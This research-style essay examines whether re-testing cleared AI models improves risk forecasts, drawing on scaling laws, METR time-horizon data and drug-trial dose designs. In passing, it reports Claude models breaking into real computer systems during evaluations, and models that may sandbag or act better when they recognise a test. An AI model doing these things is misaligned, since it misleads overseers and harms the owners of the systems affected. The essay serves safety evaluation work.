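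Tier 2 runs are almost useless for locating the limit in both columns, although they carry more than twice as much information as tier 1 runs. An unexpected failure at tier 3 raises the curve near the limit, so the estimated limit moves down. An unexpected failure at tier 1 makes the curve look flatter, as if risk were rising slowly, so the estimated limit moves up. These effects cancel about 1.8 tiers below the limit, very close to tier 2. The point where they cancel depends on how the developer divides the runs among the tiers.

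The effect at tier 1 should make a safety team uneasy. If evaluators find an unexpected danger in their weakest model, this calculation implies that they can scale further than they thought. That follows if the curve is right, but many people would sooner conclude that the curve is wrong.

The gain from backfilling looks modest in terms of risk. With three tiers tested, the 95 percent interval for the risk at tier 4 runs from 13 to 56 percent. Another 100 runs at tier 3 narrow it to between 15 and 50 percent, while 100 runs at tier 4 itself narrow it to between 22 and 39 percent. A developer who relied on backfilling would therefore still not know whether tier 4 was comfortably safe or well over the limit.

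This fits the small gain in the BE-BOIN simulations, and it suggests that backfilling is best done before deciding to build the next model. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, the developer writes a safety case before scaling up a leading model, arguing that the next round will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. The evidence includes scaling laws, which are curves that predict a larger model's performance from smaller ones. Backfilling could help at this stage by making those curves more precise, whereas a finished model can be tested directly.

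### Predicting large models from small ones

Researchers have more experience with scaling laws for loss, which is essentially the log-perplexity in Pachocki's proposal, than with scaling laws for danger. For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) gathered data on 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they predicted the largest model's loss from the smaller models.

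The best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent. That is close to the random variation between models of the same design trained from different random starts, which can reach 3.5 percent. Extrapolation helped, since assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent.

Models near the target were often more informative, as the formula would suggest. The clearest case was OPT, a family of language models. Choshen and colleagues predicted the results of an OPT model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using some values borrowed from other families. The error was 37 percent from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25 percent from 13 billion and 15 percent from 30 billion. But they found that the advantage of nearby models was neither strong nor consistent overall. In three families, including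 OPT, a curve fitted to data from the family's own four smallest models predicted the largest to within 10 percent.

A single unusual model can distort a fit. In the Pythia family, adding a particular larger model sometimes made the predictions worse, and comparing the models with one another did not reveal that it was the cause. Choshen and colleagues recommend training several models of different sizes rather than one size repeatedly, and they consider five models a safe number.

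That advice matters for backfilling because the four-tier illustration assumed that every model sits exactly on the curve. If real models scatter around it, another 100 runs on one model give a more precise measure of that model's own deviation, and the estimated 20 percent gain at tier 3 is too high. Adding a new model between two tiers could then be more useful. Testing saved checkpoints might serve the same purpose without further training, since fitting scaling laws to intermediate checkpoints made the loss predictions considerably more accurate. Very early checkpoints could make predictions worse, however. For some model families, the error exceeded 15 percent with all the data and fell to between 4 and 10 percent when the researchers excluded checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training.

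Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a safety team cares about particular abilities. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to predict such abilities. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three underlying measures, roughly general ability, reasoning and programming, explained about 97 percent of the variation. They then fitted logistic curves relating these measures to performance on harder tasks, using 47 weaker models to predict 30 stronger ones.

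The predictions worked well even for several "emergent" abilities, on which small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. Ruan and colleagues had so many models to compare that they could see some of these jumps were steep parts of a smooth curve. They also published their curves and found four months later that they predicted the results of 20 newer models well. On two tests of how well models act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, they predicted GPT-4's performance from that of much weaker models.

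This is the best evidence that testing cleared models can help predict how a much more capable model will perform. But the difficulty of the prediction depends on how well the weaker models already do. On two arithmetic tasks, the usual cutoff left so many near-perfect models in the weaker group that prediction became trivial, so Ruan and colleagues lowered it to a quarter of the training compute. A safety team would have a harder task, because it has to forecast before any model comes close to being dangerous.

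Ruan and colleagues also asked how many models they needed. They selected models using optimal experimental design, a method for choosing the observations that minimize expected prediction error, which relies on the same kind of calculation as the four-tier example. In a test with mathematics problems, 12 models chosen this way kept most of the accuracy of all 47 and did much better than models chosen at random. A developer with a long record of cleared models could probably also skip re-testing most of them.

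### Forecasting agents and dangerous abilities

More recent work has tried to forecast how well the best models will perform at a given date, which is harder than predicting the performance of the largest model in one family. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each to older models and testing it on newer ones. The root mean square error ranged from 8.2 percentage points for the best method to 19.7 for the worst. The best method predicted a measure of general ability from the release date, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score.

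An error of 8 points is quite good for planning software projects, but near a risk limit of 30 percent it could lead to clearing a model that should have failed. The forecasts also did not reach far ahead, as some test periods were only two months long.

Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 models on software and hacking tasks and forecast scores for January 2026. On the software benchmark, they predicted 54 percent for models with weak elicitation and 87 percent with strong elicitation. That 33-point gap, which came from how evaluators had tested the older models, was larger than the typical forecasting error. For a benchmark of AI research tasks, they had METR's scores for only eight frontier models. Their best estimate for when agents would match human experts was around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Retesting those eight models would not have given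 them more models to forecast from.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a larger dataset of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put models and benchmarks on one scale, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their formula, a model's score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. D corresponds to the limit L in the four-tier example, except that D is the capability at which a model scores 50 percent.

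Models mostly failed the newest and hardest benchmarks, so their scores came from the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues found that the difficulty estimates for these benchmarks were much more uncertain, and suspected that they were too high. The same error in a safety test would be dangerous, because it would make the limit seem further away than it is. The standard error doesn't account for this bias, because its formula assumes that the estimates are right on average.

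*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes the closest thing to a backfill design for dangerous abilities. It deals with harmful uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model to do something dangerous. Measuring uplift requires studies with human participants, which can take months, while new models arrive much faster. The paper therefore suggests reusing the studies of older models to fit a regression, U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ, where U is the uplift and each BM is a score on a public benchmark. Evaluators could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores alone.

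Under such a scheme, a new uplift study on a cleared model would add a data point to the regression, and every later forecast could use it. This is a stronger case for backfilling than the four-tier example, because the direct test of the new model may come too late to be useful. But a regression with several benchmarks needs at least as many studied models as coefficients, and preferably many more. If each study takes months, there may not be enough studied models for a long time.

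### When the next model is ahead of the trend

To forecast risk, a developer has to predict how capable the next model will be and how risky a model of that capability is. So far, the four-tier example has assumed that the next model will be exactly at tier 4.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how the first prediction can fail. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, a straight line through eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead at the earlier pace. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

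Re-testing the eight older models would not have predicted Mythos Preview's result. It would have made their scores more exact and the line more certain, so the result would have been even more surprising. The cause was something new in how Anthropic built Mythos Preview, so testing the older models could not have revealed it. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers but did not give details.

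One model is too little to show whether a trend has changed. When Anthropic let its trend line bend at Opus 4.5, progress after the bend was 1.86 times as fast as before; with the bend at Opus 4.6, it was 4.28 times as fast. METR added evidence in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

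Faster progress makes old results less useful because the next model is further from the ones the developer has tested. In the four-tier example, suppose progress doubled and the model after tier 3 landed on tier 5. Its true risk would be 54 percent, but the 95 percent interval for a forecast based on tiers 1 to 3 would run from 18 to 86 percent. In this case, smaller steps between reviews would help more than re-tests.

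Developers may also notice a change of pace late. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38 percent of cases where nothing had changed. They also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just afterwards. They chose that date as a particularly hard test, so the small error is fairly reassuring about forecasts for ordinary years.

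### Why a close fit can't rule out a jump

The second prediction, from capability to risk, can also fail without warning. Suppose a tier 4 model can do something that no weaker model can do at all, such as keeping a long deception consistent, and this raises its risk from 30 to 50 percent. Tiers 1 to 3 would behave the same whether or not tier 4 had this ability, so no number of runs on them could reveal the added risk. The standard error would still shrink with more runs, because it measures only uncertainty about the limit and slope of the assumed curve.

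It is unclear how often abilities really appear this suddenly. Ruan and colleagues showed that some apparent jumps are smooth when researchers have enough models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that although overall loss is predictable, abrupt transitions in training can make forecasts of individual abilities fail. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but, like perplexity, misses what reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, adds.

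Weaker models could still give warning of a jump if they show an early sign of it. The survey reports that a statistical model using measurements from training predicted later reward hacking, in which an AI system finds ways to score well without doing the intended task. Its ROC-AUC was 0.82, meaning that if given one case that later led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would rank the first higher 82 percent of the time. The internal mechanism behind an ability also sometimes forms before the ability shows in behaviour, so examining a cleared model's internals could be more informative than giving it another behavioural test.

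*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) takes this approach further, predicting when an ability will appear during a training run. The method passed three blind tests, but the paper does not claim that it would work on frontier models. It relied on an ability with a known precursor, and most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. Frontier developers also usually train each large model only once, so they lack comparison runs in which the ability never appears. The forecasts can also lose their calibration if a change in the training method alters how quickly abilities emerge, and such changes are common between model generations.

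### What happens when the curve is wrong

Even if risk rises smoothly, it may not follow a logistic curve. The choice of curve matters little between the tested tiers, where the data constrain the fit, and more beyond them. In medicine, *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando, 2025) compared three shapes. The logistic curve is symmetrical, the log-log curve stays closer to zero at low doses, and the complementary log-log curve climbs faster at high doses.

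The four-tier example can show the effect. Suppose the developer knows the risks at tiers 2 and 3 exactly, 5.5 and 13.6 percent, and draws each of the three curves through them:

| Curve | Risk at tier 1 | Risk at tier 4 | Risk at tier 5 | Tier where risk reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-log | 1.5% | 25% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Logistic | 2.1% | 30% | 54% | 4.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 2.1% | 32% | 63% | 3.9 |

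*Invented numbers, continuing the four-tier illustration.*

One step ahead, the curves differ by 7 percentage points, and two steps ahead by 24. A developer would clear tier 4 using the log-log curve but not using the complementary log-log curve. Re-testing tier 1 could help identify the log-log curve, but distinguishing a risk of 1.5 percent from one of 2.1 percent would take around two thousand runs. The other two curves are so similar at tier 1 that telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

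Dropping the curve altogether may not help. Wakayama and colleagues fitted a curve to the final results of a trial design that, like BE-BOIN, normally uses none. In their simulations, this improved selection of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) by about 6 percent on average, and by more than 10 percent in some scenarios. But those trials were choosing among doses that patients had mostly already taken, where a slightly wrong curve does limited damage. An AI developer would need the curve to predict results for an untested tier, where it is least reliable.

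Scaling laws have the same weakness even when researchers agree on the type of curve. The usual formula is L(x) = E + ΣAᵢxᵢ^(−αᵢ), in which loss falls towards a floor E as quantities xᵢ, such as model size and training data, grow. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for different versions of this curve that fit the same small-model results almost equally well. On artificial data, they extrapolated two fits, each within 1 percent of the best possible match, to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The two estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

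On four real sets of models, curves that fit the data at least as well as the standard method's curve disagreed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that disagreement arose because the standard method did not always find the best fit. Better software would narrow the range, but the result on artificial data shows that it would not always eliminate the disagreement. The disagreement should be much smaller for a developer stepping up by one tier, who would not extrapolate nearly as far.

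Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits instead of picking one. A safety team could do the same with several kinds of curve and plan around the one that puts the limit lowest. In the example above, the lowest limit would be tier 3.9, so the team would treat tier 4 as too risky until it had better evidence. Extra runs on cleared models would be most useful at the weaker tiers where these curves differ, and the team can identify those tiers before paying for any runs.

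## What has re-testing older AI models shown?

Re-testing has often changed the scores of older AI models, in one case by more than half, but it has rarely changed a safety decision. In the best-documented cases, new tasks and better elicitation changed the results much more than repeating the same tests could have, and no developer reported withdrawing a clearance afterwards. The clearest effect on a safety judgement was that later tests of a cleared model supported a low risk rating, which the original evidence had been too weak to support.

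### Why repeating a test is not enough

Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks and completes 50 of them. If the tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Now suppose the evaluators gave the model poor tools, and with good ones it would have completed 65 percent. Weak elicitation has then hidden 15 points. (These numbers are invented.)

A developer with a limit of 60 percent who tested the model on 10,000 tasks with the same poor tools would feel sure that it was acceptable, although it was really over the limit. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 10,000 would only reduce the typical total error from √(5² + 15²) ≈ 15.8 points to 15.0. Using good tools on the original 100 tasks would reduce it to about 5.

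A mistake of this size would be serious in the four-tier example, where risk rose by 1 logit per tier. The difference between 50 and 65 percent is 0.62 logits, so if weak elicitation hid that much risk at every tier, the developer would place the limit 0.62 tiers too high. By comparison, another 100 runs at tier 3 reduced the standard error of the limit by about 0.11 tiers.

Even for reducing sampling error, reruns help less than new tasks do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance on each of the mixed ones. With 100 such tasks and one run of each, the standard error of its success rate is 5 percentage points. Six runs of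 each task, METR's standard number, would lower that to 4.2 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 4.1. Adding 100 new tasks with a single run each would instead lower it to 3.5. In the analogy with drug trials, new tasks are therefore closer to new patients than reruns are.

### Higher scores from the same model

Better scaffolds, the software and tools built around a model, can raise its score long after its release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this effect on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. At each date, it compares the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent.

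AISI also found that, historically, the newest model in a basic scaffold scored lower on SWE-bench than the best agent built on the previous generation of models. SWE-bench measures ordinary software work, so this finding is not evidence about any clearance decision. But if better tools improve a dangerous ability as much, a developer who cleared an old model using basic tools could have underestimated that ability by more than one generation of progress.

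The gap was narrower in AISI's most recent tests. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models. It is therefore risky to assume that better tools will have the same effect on a new model as they had on an old one.

Persistence can matter as much as tools. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, which had been well above Anthropic's trend line in April. One concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

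In its first runs, Mythos Preview found nothing and wrote that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model rewrote the software that directed its work and began looking for new ideas. It found the main idea within about a week. After a billion tokens of output, it had an attack on seven-round AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, though the full cipher is still safe.

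The same model went from no result to a publishable one with a handful of short messages and a lot more computing. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model couldn't do the task, when it hadn't really tried. Repeating those runs would probably have produced more refusals to try, which would have looked like stronger evidence of safety.

The other attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, Mythos Preview found a way to halve HAWK's effective key size in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 in usage. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

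Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. Two of them looked into the key idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work. A cheaper test with a single copy might easily have ended with the rejection.

The HAWK result is weaker evidence than the AES result about the effect of effort, because Anthropic did not report an earlier attempt on HAWK with a smaller budget. Part of the surprise may also have come from asking a new question. At launch, Anthropic had shown that Mythos Preview could find errors in cryptographic software, whereas HAWK's weakness was in the mathematics itself.

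Both results raised the estimate of what an already announced model could do, but Anthropic mentions no change to the model's clearance in its account. The company says it told HAWK's designers, shared advance copies with the US government, started auditing other encryption schemes, and worked with academics on CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark for this kind of ability.

That benchmark could be more useful for a backfill design than the attacks, because a single success shows that a model can do something but gives no success rate to plot. Anthropic writes that in just one year, language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Running CryptanalysisBench on the models from that year could show whether the ability rose smoothly or jumped.

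Fine-tuning goes further than better tools or more persistence because it changes the model's weights. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler argues that companies leave out important versions specially trained to show how far someone could push a dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon, and that they underestimate the risk if they don't build and test them. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, said it was the only company to have committed to this kind of testing, but he could not tell from its public reports whether it was keeping the commitment.

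Adler's argument is about how companies should test any model, but one reader's comment turned it into an argument for re-testing. The reader pointed out that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds and fine-tuning the model for particular tasks. Someone who replied largely agreed, but added that companies sometimes already have specialised versions and don't seem to test those either.

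Test results from a specially trained version of a model matter more if outsiders could make that version themselves. If the model's weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune it, so the results realistically show what a malicious user might have. For a closed model, outsiders would have to steal the weights or use whatever fine-tuning the company offers, so the results are closer to a worst case. A developer could then reasonably keep the model's clearance while improving its security.

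### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Re-testing also lets evaluators calibrate a new test against the one it replaces, so that scores from both are on the same scale.

METR's time horizon is the best-documented example. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

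| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

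*METR's 50 percent time horizons in minutes, with 95 percent intervals.*

Individually, most of these changes could be due to chance. Only the 1106 version of GPT-4 had a new estimate outside its old interval, and it was just outside. But the estimates for the oldest models fell while those for the newer ones rose, which made the trend steeper. The best models' time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old estimates, and every 131 days on the new ones. That raises growth over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, so a one-year forecast would rise by about half.

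The old models contributed a good deal to this. Version 1106 fell by about 1.2 doublings, whereas GPT-5 rose by only 0.6. GPT-4's result affects the forecast for models that could be dangerous, even though whether GPT-4 itself can handle a four-minute task or an eight-minute one makes no difference to safety.

The steeper trend is only partly a correction. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would mean the new version measures something slightly different. The two trends since 2023 also cover somewhat different sets of models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because re-testing those models would have required major changes to their scaffolds.

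The new tasks also made individual estimates more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval used to be 11.5 times the lower end and is now 4.3 times. These intervals mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the test, so more runs of the old tasks could not have narrowed them nearly as much.

METR left out some older models because they were no longer publicly available. It ran the new tasks on two others before their developers retired them. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the weights of every cleared model, along with the scaffold and settings from its original evaluation.

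METR had also switched to different software for running its tests, which could have caused some of the changes. To check, it ran the old tasks on five models with both the old software, Vivaria, and the new software, Inspect. With Inspect, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. In a task-by-task comparison, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, whose scaffold seemed to suit them slightly better. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same results with both.

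GPT-4o's estimate fell by a third although neither the model nor the tasks had changed. If a cleared model scores a third higher in a re-test, the developer should check whether the software changed before concluding that the model is more dangerous than previously thought.

METR reported no safety decision that changed because of this, but it could affect the timing of one. A developer that planned a safety review for each doubling of the time horizon would have to hold its next review about 34 days sooner.

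AISI's comparisons go back even further, to models released in 2022. AISI only began its evaluations in November 2023, so it must have tested the earliest models after their release. Human experts scored 38 percent on its open-ended biology questions. Models from 2022 did worse, while the best models from 2025 scored up to 60 percent higher than the experts. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

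Results from older models show how quickly an ability is growing, which a single score of 60 percent cannot show. AISI usually runs each task ten times per model, so random variation between runs should have little effect on the average scores. It acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the models' maximum abilities. If it has underestimated old and new models to different degrees, the measured trend is also wrong.

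### How an index links different tests

A capability index can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so an older model's scores on an old and a new benchmark show how much harder the new one is.

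In an invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The older model scores 80 percent on the old benchmark and 20 percent on the new one, so its capability is 1.39 logits above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1.39 below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 2.77 logits harder. A newer model takes only the new benchmark and scores 60 percent, so its capability is 0.41 logits above that benchmark's difficulty and 1.79 above the older model's capability. Without the older model's result on the new benchmark, the newer model could not be placed on the same scale.

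The comparison therefore depends heavily on the linking model's score. Suppose better elicitation would have raised its score on the new benchmark to 35 percent. The new benchmark would then be only 2.00 logits harder than the old one, and the newer model's lead would shrink from 1.79 logits to 1.02. Every other model tested only on the new benchmark would also move down by 0.77 logits. With 100 questions, sampling error in the linking model's score would contribute about 0.25 logits, a third of the effect of weak elicitation.

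Weak elicitation made progress look too fast in this example, which is a fairly safe mistake. If evaluators instead tested the linking model badly on the old benchmark and well on the new one, the new benchmark would seem too easy and newer models would look weaker than they are. A second linking model could help reveal such problems. If the two models' results imply very different gaps in difficulty, something is wrong with one of the tests or with the assumption that a single scale fits both.

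Companies can add private tests to such an index. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic's version uses Epoch's method but adds results from internal benchmarks. The analysis found that scores on Anthropic's index explained more than 99 percent of the variation in METR's time horizons when time was on a logarithmic scale. It used this relationship to predict a 50 percent time horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, which METR had not yet measured.

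A developer could similarly use older models to find a cheap set of benchmarks that predicts the results of an expensive safety test. But a close match among older models is weak evidence that the benchmarks will predict the results for a much stronger one.

### The weakest measurements are at the top

METR's estimate for Mythos Preview had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, compared with 4.3 times for Opus 4.5 and 2.7 times for o3. The interval is also less trustworthy than those of weaker models because most of it lies above 16 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above that level were unreliable with its current tasks.

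METR has too few tasks that are hard for such a model. Even the enlarged test has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR learns little about the limits of what the model can do.

This was already a problem with earlier models. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes on the old test, and stressed that this range reflected real uncertainty. Choices in the analysis also affect estimates more for the most capable models. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical adjustment that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Correcting it reduced the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had a smaller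 effect on earlier ones.

The correction required no new runs. Developers who save their raw results can sometimes improve old estimates by reanalysing the data, and they should probably try this before paying for a re-test.

Re-testing weaker models would do little to improve the Mythos Preview estimate. METR needs longer tasks, and weaker models would fail almost all of them, so their results would carry little information. A few older models would still have to attempt the new tasks to link those tasks to the old scale, and the strongest older models would be the most useful for this.

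It can be unclear which version of a model evaluators have tested. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview from February or March, but Anthropic's index scores were for the version it launched on April 7. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, AISI found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its hacking tests. The index had predicted a time horizon of 40.3 hours for the launch version, so METR's result for the early version could not properly test that prediction.

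If the original test used an early checkpoint and the re-test uses the released model, a developer who compares the scores could mistake the effect of further training for better elicitation. The original clearance would also cover only the early checkpoint, which nobody is using.

### How firm is a clearance?

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the company's Risk Report and wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the original report alone. But evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model was incapable of research in key domains.

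In this case, further testing of a cleared model gave an outside reviewer a more favorable view of its clearance. Anthropic's rating stayed the same but had better support. Confirming a weakly supported decision is useful, though scores alone would not show that benefit.

METR also recommended improving Anthropic's surveys of its staff about their use of models. It suggested a larger sample, which would reduce sampling error, and different framing and more detailed answer options, which could reduce systematic error.

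The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low in its August Risk Report. That report covered newer models than the earlier one, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic had become more worried about the old models.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less faith in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief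 and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers had no chance to test the models themselves.

Their reasoning suggests that when a clearance depends mainly on what a model can't do, the most useful re-test is one that challenges it with stronger elicitation. The AES result shows how quickly an apparent inability can disappear.

In November, METR looked at the same models again, this time with much better access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had by then already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is supposed to trigger extra caution. METR based these conclusions on a wide range of internal evidence that rerunning the original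 tests would not have provided.

Assessments of newer models also draw on earlier judgements about older ones. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about trends and earlier models. It ran only a few tests itself.

Developers can also find problems by re-reading the records of old tests. In July, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

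That search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. By August, the released model had been public for about six months. Anthropic informed those affected and searched again, through roughly 481 million transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

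The wider search is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a small test of how well it works. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than other kinds of incidents.

Re-testing a model would not reveal some failures. Anthropic uses classifiers to block its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Any clearance that depended on the classifiers did not hold on these platforms, however accurately Anthropic had measured the models.

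## What if a cleared model looks more dangerous than a stronger one?

The right response depends on what the test measures. If it measures a dangerous ability, the result is most likely due to chance or a poor test of the stronger model, so evaluators should test the stronger model again. If it measures how a model tends to behave, the result may well be correct, because a weaker model can be more prone to harmful behaviour than its successor. In drug trials, researchers settle such conflicts by pooling results from neighbouring doses, but this method would often mislead an AI developer.

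### Does risk always rise with capability?

Trial designers assume that a higher dose of a drug is never less toxic than a lower one. This assumption, called monotonicity, lets them use results at one dose as evidence about another. If 20 percent of people have a DLT at the third dose, the rate at the fourth must be at least 20 percent, however few patients have taken it.

The same assumption is plausible for dangerous abilities in AI. A model that knows more biology and writes better code can usually give more help to someone planning an attack, and success rates in the UK AI Security Institute's self-copying tests rose steeply as models improved. But a small model fine-tuned for one dangerous task may beat a larger general one. A stronger model may also score below a weaker one because it refused the task or deliberately did badly. In that case, the weaker model's higher score suggests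 that the test underestimated the stronger model.

Harmful behaviour is different because it depends on what a model learned to do in training as well as on how capable it is. Anthropic recently published an example in an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives four models' scores from automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The models went through the later stages of training in the same batch. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least capable, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the most capable, scored 2.67.

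Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware of being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. But the pattern still gives some reason not to assume that misalignment rises with capability.

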